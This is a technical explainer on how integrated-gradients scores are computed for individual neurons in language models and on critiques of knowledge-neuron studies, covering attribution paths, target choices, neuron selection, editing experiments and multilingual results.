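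The one-neuron scores add up to 0 when the two neurons back each other up and to 2 when they depend on each other, although removing both lowers the output by 1 in either case. A search that uses one-neuron scores will therefore miss two neurons that back each other up for "Dublin". Whole-layer scores find them, but give each neuron ½ in both cases. Ablating just one neuron lowers the output by 0 if the two are backups and by 1 if they depend on each other, so ½ is a wrong estimate of that effect either way. To tell the cases apart, one has to ablate the neurons separately as well as together.

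Backup can arise even when neurons don't interact in any special way, because softmax levels off as a probability approaches 1. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.6 to the score of "Dublin" before softmax, together raising its probability from 0.047 to 0.953. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 0.917, so each has a one-neuron score of 0.036, and the ten scores add up to 0.36. The whole-layer path divides the full rise of 0.905 equally, giving each neuron 0.09. When the model is confident in an answer, one-neuron scores can all be small even though the layer as a whole accounts for most of the answer's probability.

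The size of a whole-layer score also depends slightly on which endpoint the sum includes. Dai and colleagues' sum leaves out $\alpha = 0$ and includes $\alpha = 1$. With 20 steps, this gives each neuron in the toy cases 0.525 when both are needed and 0.475 when either suffices, instead of ½. Including 0 and leaving out 1 swaps these two values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examines how consistent the components selected by such methods are, sums this second way, from the baseline to one step short of the actual input.

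*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors make a model refuse requests, uses the more accurate midpoint sum, which gives exactly ½ in the toy cases. For smooth functions, doubling the number of steps cuts the midpoint sum's error to about a quarter of its previous size, instead of a half.

### Which path produced the published scores?

Dai and colleagues' formula changes a single neuron, and they describe the score as accumulating the change in probability that this neuron causes. The formula and the description suggest the one-neuron path, but the running time doesn't. They report an average of 13.3 seconds on Nvidia V100 graphics processors to identify the neurons for one fact with nine prompts.

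On the one-neuron path, nine prompts need about 6.6 million forward and backward passes (36,864 × 20 × 9). The computation could finish in 13.3 seconds only if each pass took about two millionths of a second. On the whole-layer path, one backward pass gives the gradients for all 3,072 neurons in a layer, so nine prompts need only 2,160 passes (12 × 20 × 9). That leaves about 6 milliseconds for each pass, which is reasonable for a model of BERT's size.

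The published scores therefore almost certainly come from the whole-layer path, although the printed formula omits the changes in the layer's other neurons. In the BERT results, a neuron with a score of 0.1 accounts for 0.1 of its layer's total, but ablating it alone would not necessarily lower the probability by 0.1.

Later papers contain the same ambiguity. Arora and colleagues give a formula for Llama 3.1 8B that sets a single neuron to an intermediate value, but they report using only 10 backward passes. The model has more than 400,000 neurons at each token, so their program must scale many of them together. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons that help a model distinguish true statements from false ones, integrates along a line from a baseline to the actual input, but explains the score as the effect of gradually shifting one neuron's activation. These two descriptions agree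 only in special cases, because moving the input along a straight line also changes the rest of the network and need not move the neuron's activation along a straight line.

### Comparing scores from different layers

On the whole-layer path, the scores in a layer add up to the drop in probability caused by silencing that layer, so the total varies from layer to layer. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60, and silencing layer 3 at the blank lowers it to 0.50, while silencing layer 11 there lowers it to 0.05. The scores then add up to 0.10 in layer 3 and 0.55 in layer 11. A neuron with a score of 0.05 would account for half the effect of layer 3 but only an eleventh of the effect of layer 11.

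Dai and colleagues compare raw scores across all 12 layers. This is a sensible way to find the neurons with the largest effect on the answer, since every score is in units of probability. But the scores across all layers aren't shares of a single quantity, and here the totals for just two layers exceed the probability of 0.60.

Scoring neurons separately can count the same effect twice when they are in different layers. If neuron $a$ in layer 3 activates neuron $b$ in layer 11, and $b$ alone produces the answer, silencing either one removes the answer, so both get full credit. Scaling them together avoids this. If a program overwrites both activations with the same fraction $\alpha$ of their normal values, the scores add up to the effect of silencing the pair. However, $a$ now scores zero because $b$ no longer responds to it. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025)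 uses this joint approach for image models, adding up the gradients of selected neurons in several layers and integrating over one shared $\alpha$.

Arora and colleagues also trace such chains link by link, using a later neuron's activation instead of the answer as the output. On the one-neuron path, the score of $a$ for $b$ is how much $b$'s activation falls when $a$ goes to zero. They divide this score by $b$'s activation and multiply the result by $b$'s own score for the answer. If $a$ accounts for 2 of $b$'s activation of 4, and $b$ scores 0.10 for "Dublin", the link from $a$ to $b$ gets $2/4 \times 0.10 = 0.05$.

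### Moving the input instead of the neurons

Other versions of integrated gradients for neurons take their baseline from a second prompt. For "The capital of Ireland is", the second prompt could be "The capital of France is", and each neuron would start from its activation on that prompt. A neuron that favours capital cities in general may be equally active on both prompts, in which case most of these methods give it a score of zero. With a baseline of zero, the same neuron could score highly. The second prompt makes the scores more specific to Ireland, but someone has to write one that lines up with the first token by token.

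There are three main ways to get from the baseline prompt to the actual prompt. Let $x'$ and $x$ be the token vectors of the baseline and actual prompts, and let $x^{(k)} = x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')$ be the points between them. $F$ is the output, and $y(\cdot)$ is a neuron's activation on a given input.

**Conductance** is the oldest of the three. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced it in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). It starts from the ordinary integrated gradient of an input and keeps only the part that passes through neuron $y$:

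$$\text{Cond}_i^y = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In a language model this could show how much of the credit for the word "Ireland" passes through a particular neuron. Lundstrom and colleagues have a related aim for images and offer an efficient way to find the neurons behind a chosen region of an attribution map. A neuron's total conductance is the sum over all inputs, which looks expensive because it seems to require a separate derivative for each input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje removed this obstacle in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018). By the chain rule, the inputs' combined effect on the neuron is just the rate at which its activation changes along the path, so the total is

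$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\Big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

The program multiplies each gradient by how much the neuron's activation changed in that step. This takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients, because a single sweep through the inputs covers every neuron.

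**Input interpolation** comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They wanted to improve attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation in one step by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. The estimate fails when the gradient happens to be zero, so they averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They developed the method for connections between components, but for a single neuron it becomes

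$$\big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}$$

Arora and colleagues point out that input interpolation is almost the same as conductance, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change in the neuron's activation. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate along the interpolation path. If it changes mostly near the end, input interpolation gives too much weight to gradients from the beginning.

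**Activation interpolation**, which Arora and colleagues attribute to Marks and colleagues, keeps the actual prompt and moves the neuron itself:

$$\big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x;\, y = y^{(k)})}{\partial y}, \qquad y^{(k)} = y(x') + \tfrac{k}{n}\big(y(x) - y(x')\big)$$

If $y(x')$ is zero and $F$ is the probability of the answer, this is Dai and colleagues' formula. Arora and colleagues use the zero baseline for prompts that have no natural partner. Their appendix omits the factor $1/n$ from the formulas for input and activation interpolation, but their main text includes it. As with Dai and colleagues' score, the result depends on whether the other neurons in the layer change too.

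These methods all give different scores even for a small network with one input $x$, two neurons with activations $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$, and an output of $y_1y_2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score of $y_1$ | Score of $y_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation interpolation, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation interpolation, both together | ½ | ½ | 1 |
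| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Input interpolation | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |

The conductance of $y_2$ is larger because $y_2$ rises mostly late, when $y_1$ is already high and each increase in $y_2$ has more effect. Input interpolation does not account for this timing, so its scores sum to less than the total. Activation interpolation does not use the neurons' dependence on the input. When it moves both neurons together, they rise at the same rate and receive equal scores.

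Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, though they note that recent benchmarks don't include it. Its drawback in transformers is that the conductances of a feed-forward block's neurons add up only to the part of the change in output that passes through them, because the residual stream also carries information around the block. In the small network, everything passes through the two neurons, so their conductances add up to the full change. The total of Dai and colleagues' whole-layer scores is easier to interpret, because the prompt stays fixed and only the layer's own neurons change.

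### Probability, log-probability or logit

Every version also requires choosing which of the model's outputs to explain. Dai and colleagues chose the probability of the correct answer. The main alternatives are the logarithm of that probability and the logit, the model's score for a word before softmax. The table shows the one-neuron path scores under all three choices for a neuron that adds 0.6 to the logit of "Dublin" and changes no other logit, on prompts where the model is more or less confident.

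| Probability without and with the neuron | Probability score | Log-probability score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.450 and 0.599 | 0.149 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.917 and 0.953 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

With probability as the target, the neuron seems to matter most when the model is undecided. With log-probability, the neuron gets nearly full credit even when "Dublin" is very unlikely, and the model's confidence has no effect on the score if the target is the logit. These differences matter most when comparing scores across prompts or facts. Dai and colleagues set their cutoff relative to the highest score on each prompt, which removes much of the difference in scale.

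Within one prompt, the one-neuron path ranks neurons in the same order by probability and by log-probability. All the scores start from the same actual probability, so in both cases the top neuron is the one whose removal leaves "Dublin" least likely. On the whole-layer path the order can change. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = P\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial w}$$

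If "Dublin" is very unlikely when the layer's activations are near zero, the probability target gives little weight to that part of the path, while the log-probability target counts it in full. A neuron that helps raise the probability of "Dublin" from one in a million to one in a thousand may therefore get a high score with the log-probability target but a score near zero with the probability target. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the log-probability of the correct answer.

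A plain logit takes no account of competing words. A neuron that adds 0.6 to the logit of every city scores 0.6 for "Dublin", although it doesn't favour Dublin over London. Using the difference between two logits solves this. For openings such as "The parents", Arora and colleagues measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which removes whatever the two verbs have in common. A fact has no such obvious wrong answer to subtract, and the neurons that separate Dublin from London may not be those that separate it from Cork. In their experiments on US state capitals, Arora and colleagues instead add up the model's five highest logits, so the attribution explains what the model is about to say, whether or not it is correct.

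*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of Hanna and colleagues' method that needs no answer word. Its target is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after an intervention. Researchers often use the same measure to evaluate a set of selected components, so the method selects components directly by the measure used to evaluate them. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the normal input, so its gradient there is also zero, and only points further along the path provide any information. For a single fact, the target is very broad, because a neuron that changes the probability of "the" or "a" can score as high as one that changes the probability of "Dublin".

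### Answers longer than one token

Dai and colleagues limited the blank to a single word and left longer answers for future work. This excludes many names, such as "Buenos Aires", and a model may split even a one-word name into several tokens.

In a next-word model, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If "Buenos" has a probability of 0.5 and "Aires" has 0.99 after "Buenos", the whole name has 0.495. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

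$$\log p(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This makes log-probability the natural target for longer answers. Since integrated gradients is linear in the output, a neuron's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens, as long as the path is the same for each. Most of the credit in this example will probably come from "Buenos", where several cities are still plausible. "Aires" is almost certain after "Buenos", so neurons get little credit for it.

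Another approach calculates a separate probability score for each token and averages the results. It is easy to add to an existing program, but the average doesn't correspond to a change in the probability of the whole name. It also gives every token equal weight, so a neuron that only completes "Aires" after "Buenos" can get a high score for the fact about Argentina.

Longer answers also make it less clear which activations to score. The model predicts "Buenos" at the last token of the prompt, but "Aires" at the token "Buenos", so the same neuron has a different activation for each prediction. One can score the neuron's activation at each position for its effect on the token predicted there, or score only its activation at the last token of the prompt for its effect on the entire name.

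BERT raises a further problem because its prompt must contain one blank for each token of the answer. Two blanks reveal the answer's length, which rules out "Dublin" if that is a single token. BERT also fills both blanks at once, so its prediction for the second doesn't depend on the word predicted for the first. To use the sum above, one would have to fill the first blank with "Buenos", run the model again, and calculate new scores for the second.

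## From scores to a list of neurons

The method produces 36,864 attribution scores for each prompt, one per neuron in BERT-base. To get a short list for each fact, Dai and colleagues drop the low-scoring neurons on each prompt, then keep the neurons that remain on most of the fact's prompts.

### The selection procedure

For one relation, such as "capital", the procedure is:

1. Write several differently worded prompts for each fact.
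2. On each prompt, find the highest attribution score and keep every neuron that scores more than 0.2 times as much.
3. For each fact, keep only the neurons that passed on more than 70% of its prompts.
4. Average the number of remaining neurons over all facts in the relation. If the average is above 5, raise the 70% by 5 points. If it is below 2, lower it by 5 points. Repeat until the average is between 2 and 5.

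The neurons that remain are the fact's knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues include the third step because they expect some high-scoring neurons to deal with the grammar or vocabulary of a particular sentence. They call these neurons false positives. If the prompts are different enough, the false positives should change from prompt to prompt, while the neurons that express the fact should recur.

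An invented example with three prompts and five neurons shows how the cutoffs interact. Prompt A is "The capital of Ireland is __", prompt B is "Ireland has its capital in __", and prompt C is "__ is the capital of Ireland". Scores in bold pass the cutoff for their prompt.

| Neuron | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.10** | **0.04** | **0.20** | 3 of 3 |
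| 2 | **0.06** | **0.05** | 0.05 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | **0.03** | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | **0.02** | 0.01 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | **0.30** | 1 of 3 |
| Cutoff | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | |

At 70%, only neuron 1 remains, because neuron 2 qualifies on two of the three prompts, or 67%. If the other facts in the relation also have one neuron each, the average is below 2 neurons per fact, so the requirement drops to 65% and neuron 2 is included. Neuron 5 is still excluded because it matters for only one wording, even though it has the highest score in the table and a higher average score than neuron 2 (0.097 against 0.053).

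Neuron 5 also raises the cutoff on prompt C enough to exclude neuron 2. Without neuron 5, the highest score on that prompt would be 0.20, the cutoff would be 0.04, and neuron 2 would pass on all three prompts. Because the cutoff is relative to the maximum, at least one neuron passes on every prompt with a positive score, even if no neuron has much effect on the answer.

The finding that BERT uses a handful of neurons per fact therefore depends partly on the fourth step. Dai and colleagues stopped adjusting when the average was between 2 and 5, and a target of 20 to 50 would have given longer lists from the same scores. They acknowledge that if a relation's neurons were more widely spread, more of them would have to be changed to control the answer.

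The adjustment is also coarse when there are few prompts. For a relation with four prompts, the fewest that Dai and colleagues allowed, any requirement from 50% to 70% means three prompts. Lowering the requirement from 70% therefore has no effect until it reaches 45%, when two prompts are enough.

### What came out for BERT-base

The procedure found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. This is in the upper part of the permitted range, as expected if most relations started with more than 5 neurons per fact and the adjustment stopped as soon as the number fell below 5. Most of the neurons were in the top layers, although gradient-based scores may favour late layers regardless of where a fact is expressed. The fact that Kuwait is in Asia, for example, has one neuron in layer 6, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

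Dai and colleagues compared these lists with those from a simpler method that uses a neuron's activation as its score. They put the activations through the same four steps and tuned the cutoffs to the same range of 2 to 5 neurons, so the lists have similar lengths and their overlaps are comparable.

| Average number of neurons | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
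| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

With activation ranking, two facts from different relations have nearly half their neurons in common, so the method evidently finds many neurons that are strongly active whatever the sentence is about. To get a high attribution score, a neuron must be highly active and also change the probability of the particular answer. Suppressing the neurons on the attribution lists lowers the answer's probability by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the activation lists.

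The overlap of 0.09 is weaker evidence for fact-specific neurons than it seems, because facts from different relations usually have different answers, such as a city and an occupation. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" in any sentence would rarely appear on the list for a person's occupation, even though it isn't specific to any fact about Ireland.

Facts of the same relation often have the same answer. Kuwait and Japan are both in Asia, so a neuron that makes the word "Asia" more likely could be on both lists. Dai and colleagues don't report separate overlaps for pairs with equal and unequal answers, so the 1.23 shared neurons may reflect the relation, the answer or both. Comparing wordings can't separate these explanations, because every prompt for a fact has the same head entity, relation and answer. It removes neurons tied to one wording, but it can keep a neuron tied only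 to "Ireland" or only to "Dublin" as easily as one that connects the two. To change a single fact, Dai and colleagues also required that the neurons they used occur in fewer than 10% of the relation's facts.

### Do the same neurons recur across wordings?

The most direct check of the hypothesis behind the third step comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*. They took 27,610 facts from PARAREL and three next-word models: GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For each wording of a fact they made a separate list of high-scoring neurons, without Dai and colleagues' filter for recurrence, and then measured how far the lists agreed:

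$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons on more than one list}}{\text{number of neurons on at least one list}}$$

In the invented example, all five neurons are on at least one list and two are on more than one, so the consistency is 0.4. The measure is generous because a neuron counts as recurring if it appears for just two of the nine wordings. Chen and colleagues classified a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with two other methods based on integrated gradients to check that the result didn't depend on Dai and colleagues' version.

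| Model | Inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' score | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average consistency of the remaining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The last column uses Dai and colleagues' score. Even among the facts that passed, only about a fifth of the neurons appeared for more than one wording. The inconsistent facts had an average consistency of 0.03 or 0.04.

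The percentages depend on the cutoff. Chen and colleagues also used Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates the scores into two groups. With this cutoff and Dai and colleagues' score, 59% of facts were inconsistent for GPT-2, 79% for Llama 2 and 77% for Llama 3. A statistical test found a highly significant difference in consistency between the consistent and inconsistent facts, but this adds no evidence because the facts were grouped by consistency.

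The prompts may also cause some of the disagreement. Six of the example prompts in the paper's appendix have the blank in the middle of the sentence, as in "Bratislava and __ are twin cities", which doesn't suit models that predict the next word.

A low consistency score doesn't necessarily contradict Dai and colleagues, who expected many high-scoring neurons to be specific to one wording. Suppose a fact has four neurons that recur for every wording and 60 others that each appear once. Its consistency is 4/64, or about 0.06, so it counts as inconsistent, but the third step of the original procedure would find exactly the four recurring neurons. The new results show that in larger models the great majority of high-scoring neurons are specific to one wording, but most facts could still have some that recur across wordings.

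The editing experiments are better evidence on that point. Chen and colleagues took the neurons found for one wording and set their output weights to zero, so the neurons could no longer add anything to the residual stream. They then checked how often the model failed to give the original answer.

| Failures after erasing one wording's neurons | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, consistent facts | 55% | 47% |
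| GPT-2, inconsistent facts | 50% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, consistent facts | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, inconsistent facts | 34% | 4% |

For the inconsistent facts, the erased neurons clearly mattered for the wording used to find them, but the model could still answer the question in almost every other wording. If the list contained a core set of neurons that the answer depended on in every wording, erasing them should have impaired the model's answers to the other wordings too.

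Erasing the neurons for all wordings together did carry over, with a 40% failure rate on other wordings in Llama 3, but it also did a lot of harm elsewhere. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, and only 50% of unrelated prompts kept the same answer, compared with 90% after erasing one wording's neurons. For consistent facts, erasing the neurons on all the lists raised perplexity by 18%.

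### Query localization

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the assumption that a fact has its own neurons with one they call query localization. Under this assumption, the neurons belong to a particular wording of the question, and attention determines which of them become active for that wording.

To support the first part, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons and measured the change in the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found for the given wording had a considerably larger effect than changing the neurons that recurred across the other wordings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because lists that hardly overlap have few recurring neurons, and changing fewer neurons should have a smaller effect.

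For the second part, Chen and colleagues reduced the attention to positions in the sentence that received a lot of it. The neurons associated with the sentence's wording became less active and the answer became less probable, while neurons associated with other wordings, and random neurons, changed little. Increasing the attention had a smaller effect on the answer. They conclude that attention selects neurons and does not store the fact.

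The experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, but they would also depend on it under the older view. If attention no longer brings in "Ireland", the neurons that respond to Ireland will be less active, whether attention selects among stored answers or supplies part of the answer itself.

The practical result is a new way to choose neurons for editing. Instead of counting how many prompts a neuron passes on, it combines the average of the neuron's scores over all wordings, $\mu$, with their standard deviation, $\sigma$:

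$$\text{consistency-aware score} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

A neuron qualifies if it scores more than 0.3 times the highest value. For the five invented neurons, the formula gives 0.060, 0.036, 0.007, 0.008 and 0.025, and the cutoff is 0.018. Neurons 1, 2 and 5 qualify, so with three prompts the penalty is too small to exclude a neuron that matters for just one of them. In general, a neuron that scores $s$ on one of $k$ prompts and zero on the rest gets

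$$\frac{s}{k}\left(0.7 - 0.3\sqrt{k-1}\right)$$

which is negative once there are seven prompts or more. Since the number of templates in PARAREL varies widely, the same formula is lenient for some relations and strict for others.

For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons chosen this way produced a 30% failure rate on other wordings and raised perplexity by 9%. This is a much better compromise than erasing the neurons for one wording (4% and 5%) or those for all wordings (40% and 105%). In a harder test, Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts in Llama 3 one after another. The edits carried over to other wordings at a rate of 0.41 with the new selection and 0.08 with the neurons for a single wording, although results varied widely between runs.

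The experiment doesn't compare the new formula with Dai and colleagues' full procedure, which already keeps only neurons that recur across wordings. It therefore confirms that comparing wordings helps, but not that the new formula works better than simply counting how often a neuron recurs. The result also complicates the claim that the neurons belong to the wording. If selecting for consistency makes edits carry over to other wordings, then even inconsistent facts have some neurons that several wordings share.

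### Neurons that two languages share

Translating a prompt changes it much more than rewording it does, so translation is a stricter test of whether a neuron is related to the fact. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, an earlier paper from the same group, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that score highly for the same fact in English and Chinese. They used multilingual versions of BERT and GPT (m-BERT and m-GPT).

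They also change the baseline from zero to the neuron's activation on a copy of the prompt in which a neutral marker replaces one word. They repeat this for each word, add up the scores and normalize them. Scores in the two languages can differ greatly in size, so each language gets its own cutoff, again a fraction of the highest score. The neurons that pass in both languages are the "language-independent knowledge neurons".

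In m-BERT, the knowledge neurons for each language were mainly in the final layers, while in m-GPT they were in the early, middle and final layers. The language-independent knowledge neurons were concentrated in the last one or two layers of both models.

To evaluate a set of neurons, Chen and colleagues suppressed or amplified it and divided the average change in the probability of the right answer by the average change for an unrelated fact. They added the ratios for the two operations, so a higher sum means a more specific effect. The sum doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a ratio can be high simply because the unrelated fact barely changed.

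| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Those found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Those of each language, one after the other | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The shared neurons did far better than the other language's neurons on the Chinese facts but only slightly better on the English ones. The paper also states that changing the neurons of each language in turn works less well than changing the shared ones. This is true for Chinese, but for English, changing each language's neurons in turn works better in both models, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention.

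The results support the claim that some neurons affect a fact in two languages, but are mixed on how much these neurons matter. A neuron near the output could also pass in both languages because it favours a broad class of answers, such as city names. Dividing by the change for a fact of another type would not reveal this.

### Neurons that back each other up

Chen and colleagues' second finding concerns neurons that can stand in for each other. They call a set of neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function, if it meets two conditions:

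- Suppressing only some of the set lowers the probability of the answer by no more than a small amount, $T_{\text{low}}$.
- Suppressing the whole set lowers it by more than a larger amount, $T_{\text{high}}$.

For "The capital of Tanzania is __", the model might still predict "Dodoma" if either one of two neurons is switched off, but not if both are. This is the "either suffices" case from the earlier toy example.

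The number of possible sets doubles with each additional neuron, so Chen and colleagues looked only for pairs. They suppressed each knowledge neuron alone, kept the ones with little effect, and then suppressed every pair of those. They found degenerate pairs in both multilingual models. A multilingual model might store each fact once per language, which alone could explain the pairs, so they repeated the search in the ordinary BERT and GPT-2 and found degenerate pairs there too.

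How much this means depends on the two thresholds, but the paper doesn't give their values or the number of pairs. If $T_{\text{low}}$ is 0.02 and $T_{\text{high}}$ is 0.03, two unrelated neurons that each lower the probability by 0.02 would qualify, because together they lower it by 0.04.

Softmax saturation can make a pair of neurons count as degenerate even when the thresholds are well separated. In the earlier example of ten neurons that together raise the probability of "Dublin" to 0.953, removing one neuron lowers it by 0.036 and removing two lowers it by 0.095. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.08, all 45 pairs would count as degenerate, although each neuron simply adds its own 0.6 to the logit. Measuring the effect on the logit instead of the probability would distinguish this case from genuine backup, because the logit would fall by 0.6 with one neuron removed and by 1.2 with two.

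Chen and colleagues also used degenerate neurons to detect false statements. They collected the neurons from some of each relation's facts and classified a new statement as true if the neurons' average activation was high enough. With BERT on English statements, 50% of the statements the method accepted were true, and it accepted 57% of the true ones. The paper describes pairing each fact with one randomly chosen wrong answer. If the test set was balanced in this way, guessing would do about as well.

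For Chinese statements and m-GPT, the two figures were 97% and 51%. The paper compares this with asking the model directly, which accepted every true statement but had a precision of 0.02%. On a balanced test, accepting everything would give a precision of 50%, so the comparison can't fairly measure the gain.

### Seven languages and larger models

Taking the neurons that pass in every language becomes harder to satisfy with each language added, and a single unusual prompt can remove a neuron from the list. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, therefore replaced the strict intersection with a score that rewards a high average and penalizes variation, much like the consistency-aware score. They applied it first to the wordings within each language and then to the languages:

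$$s = \alpha_1\,\text{mean} - \alpha_2\,\text{standard deviation (over wordings)}$$

$$S = \beta_1\,\text{mean} - \beta_2\,\text{standard deviation (over languages, after normalizing } s)$$

The method selects a neuron if its $S$ is above a fixed fraction of the highest $S$ for that fact. The researchers built a dataset of 7,849 facts from eight relations in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish and Hungarian, with more than 170,000 prompts. They generated the rewordings with Claude 3 Opus. There are about four wordings per fact in English but only 2.6 in Hungarian, so the standard deviation is often calculated from two or three numbers.

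The printed formula for normalizing scores between the two steps has a problem because it removes differences in scale between neurons. For each neuron, it subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so every neuron gets a 1 in its highest-scoring language and a 0 in its lowest-scoring one. A neuron whose scores are all a hundred times smaller than another's therefore gets the same $S$ if they follow the same pattern, and with only two languages all neurons would be tied. Elsewhere the paper describes normalizing the scores "for each language", which would avoid the problem, so the printed formula may be a mistake.

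Cao and colleagues tested the method on m-BERT, m-GPT, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The selected neurons were again most common in the last few layers, though the next-word models also had some in early and middle layers. They then left out one part of the method at a time and measured how strongly suppressing or doubling the selected neurons still changed the answer's probability. The effect was 83% to 87% as large as with the full method when they used a single wording per language, and 91% to 94% as large when they used a plain intersection of languages. Using several wordings therefore helped more than the refined way of combining languages.

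They then edited the neurons' output weights to replace an English answer with a new one and tested the edited model in all seven languages. The averages for Llama 3 were:

| Neurons edited | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 39% | 8% |
| Intersection of languages | 50% | 46% | 11% |
| Uncertainty-weighted selection | 72% | 68% | 12% |

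The new selection does clearly better in the first two columns. But the edits also changed about 88% of unrelated answers (last column), so they damaged the model far beyond the intended fact. Cao and colleagues explain that they needed a low cutoff to reach all seven languages, so they edited many neurons. The number of edited neurons also helps explain why random neurons did surprisingly well. The edit adds the new answer's vector to each neuron's output weights, so editing enough neurons will tend to make the model produce the new answer, whichever neurons they are.

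These comparisons call for caution for another reason. For three of the four models, the intersection method's average success rate on edited prompts is identical to two decimal places in this test and in a separate test of erasing facts. Its results for individual languages differ between the two tests, so the equal averages are hard to explain as independent measurements.

In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues selected questions that the models had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, and amplified the neurons for the correct answers. For Finnish questions about membership of an organization, this corrected 45% of Llama 3's mistakes, compared with 28% for the intersection method. Amplifying the neurons can therefore promote a known answer, but the procedure can't find an unknown one, because the attribution score is based on the correct answer's probability.

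### Uses beyond facts

The same recipe works for any behaviour that researchers can turn into a set of prompts with known answers. As a step toward removing private data, Dai and colleagues selected the 20 neurons that occurred most often across all facts of a sensitive relation, such as place of birth or occupation. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) apply the recipe to social bias in two Llama models and one Qwen model. Their prompts are yes-or-no questions about whether a belief is biased, such as the belief that race influences problem-solving skills. They keep neurons that pass a cutoff relative to the highest score and recur across enough questions. They then combine the lists for race, gender and religion, and amplify these neurons whenever the model runs. With 225 questions, the method had the best average rank against seven other ways of reducing bias,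 and 45 questions gave similar results. However, two of the three question types have "Yes" as the expected answer, so a neuron that favours "Yes" in general could recur across many questions even if it is unrelated to bias.

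## What a high score says about the model's answer

A high attribution score supports the claim that, with everything else in the network as it is, the neuron raises the probability of this answer on this prompt. It doesn't show that BERT needs the neurons listed for "Dublin" to name Ireland's capital, or that they hold the fact. The score equals that rise on the one-neuron path. On the whole-layer path, which Dai and colleagues almost certainly used, it is only a share of the layer's joint effect.

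### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A neuron is necessary for an answer if the model fails to give that answer without it. Suppose setting a neuron to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.45, and no other word rises above 0.20. The neuron has a high score, but BERT still answers "Dublin" without it, so it isn't necessary. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes knowledge neurons as neurons whose suppression prevents a model from expressing a fact. This description implies that the neurons are necessary, which a high score doesn't establish.

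A neuron is sufficient if activating it produces the answer when the prompt lacks the usual information. Given the prompt "The capital of X is __", activating the neuron would have to make "Dublin" the top answer. A neuron that multiplies the odds of "Dublin" by 2.5 greatly increases a probability near one half, but raises a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.0025.

A high score for one fact does not show whether a neuron is specific to it, meaning that the neuron affects the model's answer about that fact and little else. A neuron that makes every European capital more likely can score highly for "Dublin", but removing it would also change answers about France and Spain.

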